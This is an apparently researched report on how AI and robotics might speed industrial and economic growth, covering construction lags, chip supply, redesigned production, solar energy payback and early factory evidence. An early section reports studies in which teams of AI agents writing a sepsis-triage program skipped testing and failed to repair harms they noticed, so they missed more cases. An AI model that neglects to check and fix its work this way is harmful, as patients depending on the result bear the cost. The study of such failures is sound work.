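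Another possible problem is that copies of the same AI think alike. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents that could complete up to eight jobs between them. When all nine had the same information, groups using the model Sol completed 6.0 jobs on average and groups using Gemini 5.0. Both averages rose to 7.25 when each agent received a different number, but not when all nine received the same number, which suggests that the differences helped the agents spread out. Agents using the model Haiku all made the same choice whatever numbers they received. Identical purchasing agents at a thousand factories could likewise all order from one supplier while another had spare capacity.

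Agents can also share a single goal and still leave part of the job undone. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of one project manager and eight programmers, all using Claude models. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient. Meeting both targets was impossible, so the agents had to choose a balance between them.

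Programs written by teams caught fewer cases. The gap was 59 percentage points for the most capable model, Mythos Preview, and between 1 and 5 points for the two least capable. In a second task, recommending news articles, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, so greater ability did not reliably make teams better or worse. Missing more cases also saved money, so the scores reflect a change in priorities rather than a fall in productivity.

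For factories, the cause of the gap between teams and single agents matters more than the scores. Each programmer concentrated on one module, and teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program or repair the harm they found. In the sepsis task, differences in testing, noticing and repairing accounted for 84% of the gap. A supply chain can fail in the same way if every supplier meets its own specification and nobody checks that the assembled machine works.

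Neither reviewing each other's work nor using a group chat reliably helped the teams. The most reliable remedy was to write down the overall safety requirements and make one agent responsible for the whole system, with permission to change any part of it. A company's owner could give an agent that authority over every plant, but between companies, each supplier would have to agree to let an outside agent change its work.

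## Building new plants sooner, and the hard case of chip factories

The construction lag is the time between committing materials to a new plant and getting output from it. During that time, a steel mill's concrete, beams and furnaces produce nothing, however well the steelmaker coordinates its work. AI could shorten the lag, but any remaining lag reduces the benefit of making machines more productive.

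### How delay weakens other gains

Suppose that output per unit of capital is r, that nothing wears out, and that all output becomes new capital. Without a lag, the stock grows at the rate r. With one, the capital that starts work today is capital the economy made earlier, when it was smaller. The growth rate g then has to satisfy this equation, with the lag in years:

**g = r × e^(−g × lag)**

The last term is the economy's size when it made the new capital, as a fraction of its size now.

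If the lag is two years and r is 0.693, g is 0.347 and the economy doubles every two years. Two years ago it was half its present size, so the capital arriving now is half of what it currently produces. If AI quadrupled r to 2.77, g would rise to 0.693 and the economy would double every year. The fourfold gain only halves the doubling time because a faster-growing economy was smaller, relative to its present size, when it produced the capital now arriving.

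| Lag | Doubling time, r = 0.693 | Doubling time, r = 2.77 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 12 months | 3 months | 4-fold |
| 3 months | 13.9 months | 4.7 months | 3-fold |
| 6 months | 15.7 months | 6 months | 2.6-fold |
| 1 year | 18.7 months | 8.2 months | 2.3-fold |
| 2 years | 24 months | 12 months | 2-fold |

To get the full fourfold reduction, AI would also have to cut the lag to a quarter.

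Davidson and Hadshar went from a sixfold productivity gain to a two- to fourfold cut in doubling time without calculating the step, but it can be calculated with the formula. With their figures for American manufacturing, a sixfold gain cuts the doubling time 3.6-fold if the lag is six months, threefold if it is one year and 2.5-fold if it is two. Their allowance for delay was therefore reasonable, though it doesn't correct for the overlaps in the sixfold figure. If only the threefold gain from better-run firms is real, a lag of six months to a year means the doubling time falls a little over twofold.

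### The lag for industry as a whole

The average lag between committing resources to a plant and putting them to use is shorter than the construction time, because builders don't commit everything on the first day. In a one-year project, the concrete in the foundations becomes useful a year after it is poured, while the last machines become useful within days of being installed. In Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder therefore counts the lag as about half the construction time, so a two-year lag corresponds to a four-year project.

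Binder then recalculates the self-reproduction rate with one lag for structures and another for equipment. The calculation weights each product that goes into new capital by e^(g × lag), the factor by which the economy grows while the product waits. Because this weight depends on the growth rate g and also affects it, a computer has to find g by trial. The table converts Binder's growth rates into doubling times, assuming that plants run day and night, as in an emergency.

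| Equipment lag | No structure lag | 3 months | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 11 months | 11 months | 12 months | 14 months | 17 months |
| 3 months | 12 months | 13 months | 13 months | 15 months | 18 months |
| 6 months | 13 months | 14 months | 14 months | 15 months | 18 months |

Delay alone doesn't prevent fast growth in these results. Even if every building had a two-year lag, the economy would double in about a year and a half.

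Faster building also saves little time on its own. Binder thinks robot crews working day and night, with AI planning the logistics, could finish a factory in three to six months instead of the usual one to two years. If equipment arrives with a lag of about five weeks, this shortens the doubling time by one to three months.

The savings are larger in an economy that already gets more from its machines. Binder's summary assumes lags of six months for structures and one month for equipment, and also allows for costlier mining and a move away from fossil fuels. At present operating hours, the lags lower the growth rate from 0.51 to 0.45, or by 12%. If every plant ran 168 hours a week, they would lower it from 1.20 to 0.95, or by 21%. Running plants round the clock therefore multiplies growth by 2.4 without lags and by 2.1 with them.

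### How quickly people already build

Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, which Binder takes as roughly the best current practice for a large industrial site. Data centres are now among the most urgent projects, but the largest take much longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives about two years for a 1.2-gigawatt site in Abilene, Texas, and four to five years for a larger one called Hyperion. Companies build in phases so that the first halls can start work while crews build the others.

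These builders have strong reasons to hurry. Duke University's *Not Your Grandfather's Data Center* reports that a six-month change in the schedule of a one-gigawatt data centre can move revenue by more than $2 billion. The article attributes part of the remaining slowness to poor coordination, because companies still negotiate contracts and staff projects in ways that suited a slower industry. AI could plausibly help with this coordination.

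Construction is also easier to speed up for some buildings than for others. Part 5 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* describes the shell of an industrial building as structurally simple and largely mechanised. Excavators level the site, pumps deliver the concrete, and crews often cast the walls flat on the floor slab and tilt them upright. An automated economy could repeat a few standard designs at many sites. Fitting out a chemical plant or chip factory is harder because installers have to connect a lot of equipment in a confined space. The Shanghai record is therefore a better guide to warehouses and assembly plants than to refineries.

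### Paperwork, queues and building work

In Part 3, Binder gives each industry its own lags, based on actual construction and production times, and adds the time that heavy industries need to bring a finished plant up to normal output. In the version where AI and robots do all the work, Binder removes all regulatory and administrative time and assumes physical work proceeds at the fastest speeds anyone has demonstrated. The economy then grows at 0.68 a year, compared with 0.79 without delays, and still doubles in about a year.

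The assumption that the paperwork can be removed depends on governments as much as on AI. An AI could draft a permit application overnight, but the office that receives it might still take a year to decide.

Binder also leaves out queues. A large power transformer takes about three months to make, but customers wait years for one. An airliner takes nine to twelve months to assemble and has a similar backlog. In an economy whose industries had grown in proportion to one another, manufacturers would have enough capacity and the queues would disappear, so it makes sense to leave them out when estimating a steady growth rate.

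An actual expansion would have to begin with today's order backlogs. Simple Thread's *The Equipment Doesn’t Wait for the Approval* puts global orders for gas turbines at 110 gigawatts, against manufacturing capacity of 60 to 70 gigawatts. Lead times for new combined-cycle gas plants have risen from three and a half years in 2023 to five. Some data-centre operators have turned to jet engines from grounded aircraft for temporary power.

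Turbine makers can't clear the backlog just by hiring more suppliers. Turbines depend on advanced casting and heat-resistant coatings, which require deep expertise, according to an article in Utility Dive. Suppliers who join too quickly may produce lower-quality parts that wear out sooner. AI could spread some of that expertise, but new suppliers would still have to show that their parts last.

Extra workers could shorten construction more than any other stage of opening a new plant. Worker shortages are the main reason for delays to American construction projects, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Bubble Is Getting Closer to Popping*, and more than 80% of contractors have unfilled jobs. PwC's *The real risk to the AI economy* estimates that a single 250,000-square-foot data centre can need about 1,500 skilled tradespeople. Filling these jobs with robots would be a gain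 from replacing workers. Better direction of crews would save the time they lose between tasks, for instance when electricians arrive before the walls are up.

Real output per American construction worker was more than 30% lower in 2020 than in 1970, according to an article from the Richmond Fed. In a paper for the Aspen Institute, Potter (2025) attributes much of construction's poor record of improvement to the difficulty of improving one part of the process without adding costs elsewhere. For example, a wall made in a factory may save labour on site but cost more to transport. But output per worker doesn't measure building speed, and most builders try to keep costs down. In an economy that doubled every year, opening a plant a month earlier would be worth the cost of the extra lorries.

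### Steps that more workers can't hurry

Concrete takes about a month to reach full strength, however many robots are on the site. The heat-resistant lining of a furnace has to cure before anyone can light the furnace, and chemical plants have to condition their catalysts. Binder's list of such limits also includes the time chip factories need to learn to make working chips.

A planner can often keep these steps from holding up the rest of a project. A factory can cast concrete beams in advance and let them harden for two weeks while crews prepare the site. The beams still tie up material while they harden, which slows a fast-growing economy, but only slightly, because two weeks is short compared with a doubling time of a year.

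Production also takes time. Binder allows three days for iron and steel, a week each for aluminium and cement, and 90 days for the most advanced chips, whose silicon wafers pass through thousands of steps. The faster version of the calculation cuts production times to a third in every industry except farming and forestry, so the most advanced chips would take 30 days. This assumption may be too generous for chips, because better scheduling could shorten the waits between machines but would not speed up the steps themselves.

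### An engineer's case that chip factories would barely speed up

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* compares the ways AI could help produce better AI, and finds that chip production probably involves the longest delays. An engineer who develops AI systems for a Samsung chip factory in the United States estimated that AI able to do all office work at ten times human speed would increase the growth of chip production by only 20 to 30% over the next two to three years, even if capable humanoid robots also arrived.

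| Chips | Expected growth per year | With AI and robots | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 7% | 8.4–9.1% | from 10 years to 8–9 years |
| Most advanced | 14% | 16.8–18.2% | from 5.3 years to 4.1–4.5 years |

The engineer's first reason is the supply of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Each costs about $300 million and weighs 180 tons, and buyers wait 12 to 18 months. Assembly takes four or five months, or seven to nine including installation at the factory. ASML's suppliers would have to expand too, and some of their work, such as grinding the optics, is slow and extremely precise.

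The post gives ASML's output as about 65 EUV machines a quarter in one place and 65 a year in another. The yearly figure is much closer to other estimates. According to Wallstreetcn (2026), the founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis put output at fewer than 100 a year and thought EUV output might set the upper limit on AI computing after 2028. If ASML started from 65 machines a year and doubled its output annually, it would make 260 a year two years later. The engineer would treat an increase to more than 200 within two years as evidence against the forecast.

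The second obstacle is learning to make working chips. A new process starts with many defects, so its yield, the share of chips that work, is low. A small change at step 50 may cause a fault at step 350, and nobody can simulate all the interactions. Engineers therefore run real wafers, examine the failures, adjust the settings and try again. At the leading edge this has taken one to two years. AI could find the cause of a fault much sooner, but each trial would still have to wait for the wafers to pass through the factory. If a full run takes three months and each trial depends on the one before, engineers can run only four trials a year.

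AI could learn more from each trial by testing many settings on different wafers at once. It could also test a few steps without finishing the chip, though a fault that appears 300 steps later would show up only in a longer run. Some faults appear only when a factory makes a thousand wafers a day. The total time might therefore fall well below one to two years, but probably not to weeks.

According to the engineer, humanoid robots would add little to an advanced chip factory because machines already do nearly everything there except maintenance and repair. The robots would need months of testing before anyone trusted them with $300 million machines. Even perfectly reliable robots might raise output by less than 1%, by spoiling fewer wafers.

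The engineer is moderately confident about these obstacles but calls the 20 to 30% figure a guess. The figure is also narrower than an estimate of how fast chip production could grow, because the starting rates of 7% and 14% are forecasts for an industry that builds what it expects to sell, and the engineer raises both by the same proportion. An economy that put all its output into expansion would order far more factories. The period of two to three years also makes a low estimate likely. A new chip factory takes two to four years to build, so most of the capacity that opens in that time will come from projects already under way.

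Chipmakers can expand faster when demand is strong enough. In 2023, Nvidia's customers waited up to 11 months for servers because the Taiwanese company TSMC couldn't package enough chips together with their memory. McKinsey reports that TSMC responded by adding capacity faster than it ever had. But packaging is only one stage of production, and according to Epoch AI, even upgrading a chip factory takes about two years.

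Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt, in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, judge that a shortage of expertise is the main limit on manufacturing and will hold it back until at least 2034, though they consider a significant expansion plausible. The Samsung engineer disagrees, at least about technicians, since entry-level training can take as little as 8 to 10 weeks. If Negele and colleagues are right, AI that can do the experts' work would relax the main constraint, and chip production could speed up by much more than 20 to 30%.

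### Three-year mines in an economy that doubles every year

A slow step doesn't have to slow the whole economy by the same amount. An exchange about mines in Davidson and Hadshar's discussion with their readers illustrates why. One reader objected that opening a mine usually takes more than a decade of exploration and feasibility studies, 1.8 years of planning and permits, and 2.6 years of construction and setting up production. A mine also has to be where the minerals are, while a robot factory can go almost anywhere. The reader concluded that raw materials would expand much more slowly than the robots that needed them.

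One author asked how much of this time was bureaucracy, and how much faster miners could go if they worked day and night with ten times the money. But in the main reply, the author accepted that a mine takes three years to open. If the number of robots doubles every year, they can start enough mines at once to multiply the total by eight every three years. The number of mines then also doubles every year, even though no single mine opens sooner. The economy has to devote more of its work to mining, which the author thought manageable because mines cost much less than the rest of industry's physical capital.

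The lag formula measures the burden of this solution. Suppose an economy would double every year if all its capital started work at once, but part of that capital takes three years to build, with spending spread evenly over that time. Materials committed three years early come from an economy one-eighth as large, so they take up eight times as large a share of its output as the same materials would on opening day.

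| Share of capital that takes three years to build | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| none | 12 months |
| 4% | 13 months |
| 20% | 16 months |
| half | 19 months |
| all | 22 months |

Binder estimates that mining makes up roughly 4% of the supply chain for new capital, so mines that take three years to build would add only a month to the doubling time. Even if everything took three years to build, the economy would double in less than two years.

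Binder gives a similar answer about chips. A reader of Part 1 thought that advanced chip production might be the main obstacle to doubling physical capital every year. Binder replied (as djbinder) that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, and that such an economy could make up for long lead times with a larger chip industry. In his fastest-growing economy, electronics of all kinds make up 6.4% of output and data centres 0.5%. He added that he had not investigated chips in detail, and that a bottleneck could be hidden inside a larger industry in the data.

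### Where starting many at once fails

The mines argument holds only if people started enough mines three years ago, as they will have in an economy that has been growing fast for years. At the start of a boom, the mines that open during the first three years are the ones people planned before it, and starting eight times as many new projects doesn't make any mine open sooner. Until the new mines open, industry has to get more from existing mines, recycle metal or use less of it.

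The same reader pressed Binder on this, doubting that heavy spending could make up for long lead times in such a complex industry and suggesting that chips might become the bottleneck after the fourth doubling, even if they weren't at the first. Binder's reply about chips concerned how fast an economy could grow once it had the right mix of industries, which Binder had separated from how fast today's economy could expand. Binder was also sceptical of a chip bottleneck during the transition, but had less basis for that view.

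Starting many projects at once also fails when they all need the same scarce part. A company can pour the foundations for eight chip factories, but if it has lithography machines for only one, the other seven will stand empty. ASML can't build more machines until its suppliers make more mirrors and lasers, and those suppliers may first need new plants of their own. These delays add up. If a mirror maker needed a year to expand, and assembling and installing the machines took another eight months, the first extra chips would be nearly two years away, not counting the time needed to improve yields. An economy that planned ahead could expand every stage of the supply chain at the same time, but the parts already available would limit how much it could expand.

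Learning by trial is harder still to speed up this way. Running the same experiment in eight factories at once teaches little more than running it in one, and a fifth trial can't be designed using the result of the fourth until the fourth has finished. However, once a process works in one factory, others can copy it, so the delay applies mainly to each new generation of chips and much less to each new factory. Copying depends on access to the knowledge. TSMC made 90% of the world's advanced chips in 2024, according to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review, so much of what AI would need to copy belongs to one company.

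Making older kinds of chip would avoid some of these limits. Another participant in the discussion of Part 1 suggested that EUV lithography might be hard to expand quickly, but that more factories for chips with larger features could be built fairly easily. These chips do less work for the same electricity, so relying on them would require more power stations and data centres. That might still be better than waiting years for more advanced chips.

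How much a chip shortage would matter depends mostly on how much computing AI needs to replace a worker. If it needed a thousand times as much as Binder assumes, replacing each dollar of yearly wages would take $50 of computing equipment instead of 5 cents. Chip factories and data centres would then make up most of the capital stock, and the long time they take to build would slow the whole economy. Binder acknowledged that costs this high could slow growth considerably, but expected them to fall quickly as AI became cheaper to run.

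## Redesigning machines and production methods for speed

A plant built with less steel, concrete and machinery needs less capital for the same output. Today's plants use a lot of all three because companies designed them for expensive workers, cheap borrowing and slow growth. None of these conditions would hold in an automated economy that doubled every year. Binder considers a doubling time of one year conservative because the estimate is based on industry keeping its 2017 methods.

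In Part 3 of the series, Binder estimates how much faster the economy could grow if every industry could change its methods using only existing technology. The estimate starts from an economy with round-the-clock plants and the fastest construction, which grows at 0.68 a year.

### Factories without people

If robots and AI did all the work at a mining company, it would not need to buy lunches for staff, rent offices for managers or pay for payroll software. Its excavators would not need cabs with seats and dashboards.

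Binder went through the input-output table row by row and removed whatever exists only for workers. He removed offices, shops and hotels but kept warehouses. Factories would still need walls and a roof, but not toilets, locker rooms or car parks. Binder had no data on what such features cost, so he cut the cost of factories, vehicles and mobile machinery by 10% as a rough estimate. Legal and accounting services were also hard to divide, because some of that work concerns employment law and payroll, but a company run by AI would still need audits.

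These cuts raise the growth rate from 0.68 to 0.88 and shorten the doubling time to nine and a half months. Most of the saving comes from office and commercial buildings. Binder is more confident about this than about any other change to production methods, and it requires no special skill from the AI. It does require nearly complete automation, because even one technician on a night shift needs lighting, heating and a safe place to walk.

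### Cheaper equipment that wears out sooner

A machine that lasts 30 years is a good investment when the economy grows slowly. If the economy doubled every year, it would be about a billion times larger by the time the machine wore out, so the machine's later output would hardly matter. It would be better to build two flimsier machines now than one that lasts.

Today's equipment is designed for a much lower return on capital than a fast-growing economy would offer. Companies pay about 5% a year, after inflation, to tie up money in equipment. If they have chosen their designs well, saving another $100 on equipment must cost them about $5 a year in extra wear, or they would already have changed the design. In an economy growing at 0.88 a year, that $100 of equipment would yield about $88 a year elsewhere, so the cheaper design would be much better.

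In the earlier example, capital of 100 produces 50 a year and loses 10 to wear. If a redesign gets the same output from capital of 80, but wear rises to 11, the growth rate is (50 − 11) ÷ 80, or 0.49, and the doubling time falls from 1.7 years to 1.4.

Designers can't keep making everything lighter, because the load on a foundation determines its size and the current in a power line determines how thick the wire must be. Binder therefore tried two versions of the calculation. The first cuts the capital needed by 10% across the board, which he thinks is probably conservative. The second sets a separate limit for each kind of equipment, and he isn't sure industry could reach those limits. On its own, the second version raises the growth rate from 0.68 to just under 0.85, with about half of the gain coming from buildings and other structures.

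The individual limits are guesses by Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which listed the main components of each kind of equipment and judged which could be made more cheaply. No measurements support them. Binder considers the total more reliable than the individual limits, because most equipment has a core that nobody could shrink much. The calculation also leaves out breakdowns. If lighter machines broke down more often, plants would run for fewer hours than it assumes.

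### More labour and less machinery

A furniture factory can cut panels on one large automatic machine, or it can have many workers cut them with cheap saws. High wages favour the large machine. Since robots and computers could replace a worker for about 8% of the present wage, many plants would do better with more robots and simpler tools.

How far plants would switch depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital. If it is zero, a plant needs the two in fixed proportions, so cheaper labour does not change the mix. If it is one, a tenfold fall in the price of labour leads the plant to use ten times as much labour per unit of capital. If it is 0.5, a 12.5-fold fall, to 8% of the old price, leads the plant to use about 3.5 times as much.

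With Binder's central value for the elasticity, half of all industries would cut their ordinary machinery per unit of output by more than 50%, and half would more than double their use of robots and computers. He warns against taking the results too seriously. Economists estimated the elasticity from small changes in wages, and nobody has seen how factories respond when labour becomes 92% cheaper.

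### Steel mills from 1947

We can also estimate this gain without assuming an elasticity by looking at old production methods, such as those of the 1947 steel mill, which had more workers and less machinery.

Binder imagines the American economies of 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017 as islands, each using the methods of its own time. The 2017 island supplies all the robots and computers. The islands can trade goods that have changed little, such as electricity and aluminium, but each must provide its own construction and business services, because these have changed too much to compare. A computer then finds the combination of sources that lets the whole group grow fastest.

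Only 97 of the 398 industries make products that Binder could compare across the years. The most reliable comparisons use physical units such as tons and kilowatt-hours, while the least reliable use inflation-adjusted sales, mostly to compare machinery made in 1987 and 2017. The best combination takes much of its heavy industry from the oldest tables and most of its machinery from the 1987 table.

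The table combines these methods with the other changes. It includes the modest gain from raising average plants to the standard of the best and allows for construction time.

| Changes to production | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 | 12 months |
| No capital or services for workers | 0.88 | 9.5 months |
| No capital or services for workers; older methods where physical units allow a comparison | 1.12 | 7.4 months |
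| No capital or services for workers; better management; cheaper equipment; more labour | 1.28–1.41 | 5.9–6.5 months |
| No capital or services for workers; better management; cheaper equipment; older methods for all 97 industries | 1.69–1.84 | 4.5–4.9 months |

The island calculation could be too low, because each plant has to use everything from its own time. A 1972 aluminium smelter has to use 1972 builders and law firms, even if newer ones would be better. The calculation could also be too high, because some old plants may have needed less capital because they lacked pollution controls, and 1947 steel may not be good enough for a modern machine tool.

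### How much depends on superhuman ability

Binder's central estimate is a growth rate between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling time of four to eight months, and he doubts that known methods would allow much faster growth. The evidence is strongest near the bottom of this range. A rate of 1.12 depends only on removing capital for workers and on comparisons in physical units. Higher rates rely increasingly on Claude's guesses about equipment, an elasticity extrapolated far beyond the data, or price comparisons of old and new machinery.

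A growth rate of 1 to 2 is 1.8 to 3.6 times Binder's original baseline of 0.56. Most of this increase has causes other than superhuman AI, though it is similar in size to the two- to fourfold cut in doubling time that Davidson and Hadshar expect from superhuman AI. Robots can work at night and don't need offices. Cheap robot labour makes simpler machinery worthwhile, and fast growth makes durable machinery a poor investment. Of the changes in the table, only better management directly measures the gain from running plants better.

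Faster production would still require redesigning thousands of machines and relearning methods that no factory now uses. AI systems as capable as ordinary engineers could do this work if there were enough of them. Superhuman AI engineers might finish sooner or find better designs, but Binder's estimate doesn't include either benefit.

The estimate also assumes that industry keeps burning fossil fuels. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4 Cheap Power*, Binder compares two economies that run day and night without capital for workers, apparently before any allowance for construction time. With today's mix of energy, the economy could grow at a rate of 1.15 a year and double in seven months. If it ran on electricity from today's solar farms, it would grow at 0.48 a year and double in 17 months. Growing faster without fossil fuels would require a cheaper way to produce power.

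### Solar panels that last one year

An economy's growth is limited by how long its power system takes to generate the energy used to build it. Binder calculates that today's solar farms take 1.6 years, which limits growth to a rate of 0.64 per year. Better factory management could raise that limit only if it reduced the energy needed to build new solar farms.

Today's panels take so much energy to make partly because manufacturers build them to survive about 25 years outdoors. Binder, with help from Claude, designed a system to last one year. Robots would unroll its panels, which are plastic films similar to the sheets farmers lay over soil, and fasten them to the ground with steel staples. Each panel contains two layers of perovskite, a family of crystals that absorb sunlight well. Each layer is half a thousandth of a millimetre thick.

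A square metre of this film weighs about 100 grams and takes 4.1 megajoules to make. At a sunny site it would deliver an average of 40 watts over day and night, so it would produce as much energy as it took to make in about 28 hours.

Storing the power and sending it to where it can be used adds much more to the payback time, which rises to 10.4 days with iron-air batteries and a 1,000-kilometre power line. These batteries store energy by turning iron ore into iron and release it by letting the iron rust.

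The factories that make all this equipment also take energy to build, and in an economy that doubles every two weeks, the average factory has had only about three weeks to pay it back. To include factories, Binder multiplies the payback time of each manufacturing step by the number of days its plant must run before the energy passing through it equals the energy that went into building it. Aluminium smelting, for example, contributes about 3 days × 16 days. The total for all the steps is 154, and the highest possible growth rate per day then satisfies:

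**growth rate × (10.4 + 154 × growth rate) = 1**

The limit on the growth rate is 0.054 a day, or a doubling time of 13 days. The next table shows how this limit changes as the calculation includes more of the costs.

| What the calculation includes | Shortest possible doubling time |
|---|---|
| Energy to make the power system | 7 days |
| Also the energy to build its factories | 13 days |
| Also the time to make materials and build the factories | 16 days |
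| Factories as capital-intensive as today's, without construction time | 32 days |

Binder also varied the length of the power line, the use of storage, and the time materials spend in transport. The limit stayed between about ten days and a month, even when every step in the supply chain added twelve days of delay.

Several parts of the design are unproven. Nobody yet makes panels with two perovskite layers on a large scale, and one of the battery's catalysts has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests but would need to last a year. Claude also estimated the size of the factories and how long they would take to build. Known reserves of iodine and caesium, which the perovskite contains, would run out at around 100 terawatts, a few doublings beyond the world's present power supply. Seawater could supply more iodine, and Binder expects that other designs could do without caesium.

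Human engineers could plausibly develop such a system, given time. Binder allows for decades of engineering progress but describes the result as not especially sophisticated, since most of its speed comes from using little material and accepting a short working life. Physics also limits how much superhuman engineers could add. The best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the theoretical minimum energy. If producing every material took only the minimum energy, the payback time would fall from 10.4 days to 3.4.

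Even if solar power doubled every two weeks, the whole economy would take longer to double. In Binder's model, even free energy raises the growth rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5, because machine tools, steel and other equipment then limit growth. Robots, vehicles and chips have longer supply chains than solar film, and Binder finds it much harder to calculate how fast they could multiply.

### Learning from each doubling

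Products usually get cheaper as companies make more of them. An experience curve describes this pattern by how many times total production must double before the cost halves. Davidson and Hadshar use it to estimate how growth could speed up after the first robot factories. If a robot costs half as much to make, the same factories can make twice as many, and the growth rate roughly doubles.

They found no trustworthy data for robots, so they collected estimates for other products.

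| Product | Doublings of production needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|
| Computer chips | 0.2 |
| Hardware | 1–2.5 |
| The economy as a whole | 3 |
| Chemicals | 1–10 |
| Energy | 2–10 |

One reader thought the chip figure should be about two, like the others. Davidson and Hadshar still treat chips as an exception, and conclude that the number of robots would probably double one to five times before its growth rate doubled.

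Whether the answer is one or five matters a great deal. Suppose the number of robots takes a year to double at first, and its growth rate then doubles in steps.

| Doublings before the growth rate doubles | Time until robots double every 3 months | Increase in the number of robots by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 years | 4-fold |
| 3 | 4.5 years | 64-fold |
| 5 | 7.5 years | about 1,000-fold |

Past experience curves may not be a good guide to a robot economy, because they measure total cost, including wages, and industry has often cut that cost by replacing workers with machinery. If labour were cheap, engineers would concentrate on using less machinery, but there is little evidence about how quickly they would succeed. Davidson and Hadshar add that growth would slow if the cost of factories or infrastructure fell more slowly than the cost of robots.

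One reader objected that a superintelligence should learn faster than these curves suggest, because it needs fewer experiments. One author replied that it might learn ten times as much from each robot produced, but that this would be a one-time gain. An economy that would have needed 100 billion robots to reach monthly doublings might reach that rate with 10 billion, and then improve at the old pace.

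Even a one-time gain could be large. The author's figure of ten times as much experience is only an intuition, but it would be equivalent to 3.3 doublings of production. If three doublings halve the cost, the growth rate would slightly more than double, and if five do, it would rise by about 60%.

The reader doubted that the advantage would stay fixed. Modern engineers, using physics and precise measurements, can build a rope bridge that carries the required load on the first attempt, while earlier builders might have needed a thousand failures. The author accepted that a superintelligence might find new ways of doing research and learn 10,000 times as much as people do from the same production. The gain might then arrive gradually and look like a permanently steeper curve. If it takes three doublings to halve the cost, that advantage would eventually raise the growth rate about twentyfold,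 as long as nothing else limited it.

Davidson and Hadshar also extended the curves to the largest number of robots the Earth could support. Manufacturers have made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots, and 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could power about 100 trillion. Over that increase, the curves imply a final doubling time of a few days, a few hours or less than a second, depending on how steep they are. A doubling time of less than a second is absurd, and Binder's solar system could not supply energy nearly fast enough for one of even a few hours.

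### Smaller machines

The engineer who estimated that a machine shop could copy itself in about a year found that making everything smaller would give the largest further gain. A lathe one-fifth as long, wide and high weighs 1/125 as much. If its cutting tool moves as fast as a full-size lathe's, the tool crosses each proportionally smaller part in a fifth of the time, so the lathe makes its own weight in parts five times as fast.

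The engineer calculated a doubling time of about five weeks, assuming fivefold smaller machines, longer running hours and shorter-lived equipment. Tiny products would be of little direct use, but most of the small factories could keep copying themselves while a few built larger machines. Davidson and Hadshar make a similar argument. They expect machines to become smaller and smaller, partly because smaller objects have more surface area for their weight and can take in material faster.

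The engineer said that ovens, electric motors and processes that depend on the spread of heat would gain less from shrinking. Precision also gets harder, since a part that can be off by a tenth of a millimetre at full size can be off by only a fiftieth of a millimetre at one-fifth the size. If small machines process five times as much metal for their weight, they also need about five times as much power. Shrinking the machines doesn't make a field of solar panels collect more sunlight, so today's solar farms would limit this economy to doubling about once a year.

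Building machines from individual molecules might require superhuman engineering, though building them at one-fifth of the usual size would not. Nobody has shown that a general-purpose molecular machine is possible.

### Fruit flies and rats

Animals are complex machines that copy themselves. A fruit fly takes seven days to grow from egg to adult and can lay up to 100 eggs a day, so two flies could become about 200 in eight days, a doubling time of little more than a day. Rat populations in good conditions double in about six weeks. From these examples, Davidson and Hadshar concluded that robot populations might eventually double in days or weeks.

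In a comment under Davidson and Hadshar's post, the author who conceded that the comparison with flies did not give a true upper limit added that it could also be too optimistic. Flies copy only themselves, while an industrial system has to make all the machines an economy uses. The author doubted that flies were strong or intelligent enough to do that.

Another reader proposed using fast-breeding animals directly. AI would write the DNA of fly-sized creatures that multiply quickly and then merge into large "biorobots", much as a caterpillar turns into a butterfly. If a thousand one-milligram creatures doubled in number every two days, then after 50 doublings, or 100 days, they would have enough mass for 10 billion robots of 100 kilograms each.

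The calculation is correct, but the biology is speculative. Metamorphosis changes the form of one animal, and the author knew of no case in which it combined many into one. Larger and more complex animals also reproduce more slowly, and no one knows how to give a fly arbitrary instructions. Another critic argued that designing such creatures would take a superintelligent understanding of biology, and that an AI with that understanding would make the growth of ordinary industry irrelevant. The flies would also need about a billion tons of food or more, which some other part of the economy would have to produce at the same speed.

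Binder raises a similar problem with algae, some of which double every couple of hours. Algae can't generate electricity, form solid structures or send energy over long distances, so they could not power an industrial economy. Nanotechnology might do all of these things, but it would still need batteries and power lines, so it would take weeks to double. If it could do all its work where it collected sunlight, Binder's energy calculation would not rule out doubling in several days.

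## What AI has achieved so far in factories, warehouses and power systems

AI already schedules production, routes robots and adjusts valves in some ordinary plants. The gains so far are mostly modest, and few are increases in output from the same machines. In the largest study of AI in factories, productivity fell at first.

### American factories before chatbots

*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses census surveys to compare manufacturers that relied on AI to different degrees. One dataset covers about 55,000 firms that reported their use of AI in 2017. The other covers about 28,500 plants in 2021, whose managers answered questions about AI in scheduling, quality control, maintenance and other work. About 23% of American plants used some AI in 2021, but only for a small part of production. The systems they used, such as machine vision and predictive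 maintenance, predated the release of chatbots like ChatGPT.

The researchers combined the answers into an index of AI use. The table shows how productivity differed, or changed, when the index was one standard deviation higher.

| Comparison | Difference in productivity |
|---|---|
| Similar plants in 2021 | 1.3% lower, counting all inputs |
| The same firms in 2012 and 2017 | about 2% lower |
| Plants whose use of AI depended on having the expertise | 44% lower, counting all inputs |
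| Growth of surviving firms from 2017 to 2021 | 0.3% higher, per worker |

In the raw data, plants with more AI look more productive. The advantage disappears after controlling for size and industry, and becomes a small disadvantage after controlling for equipment and management as well.

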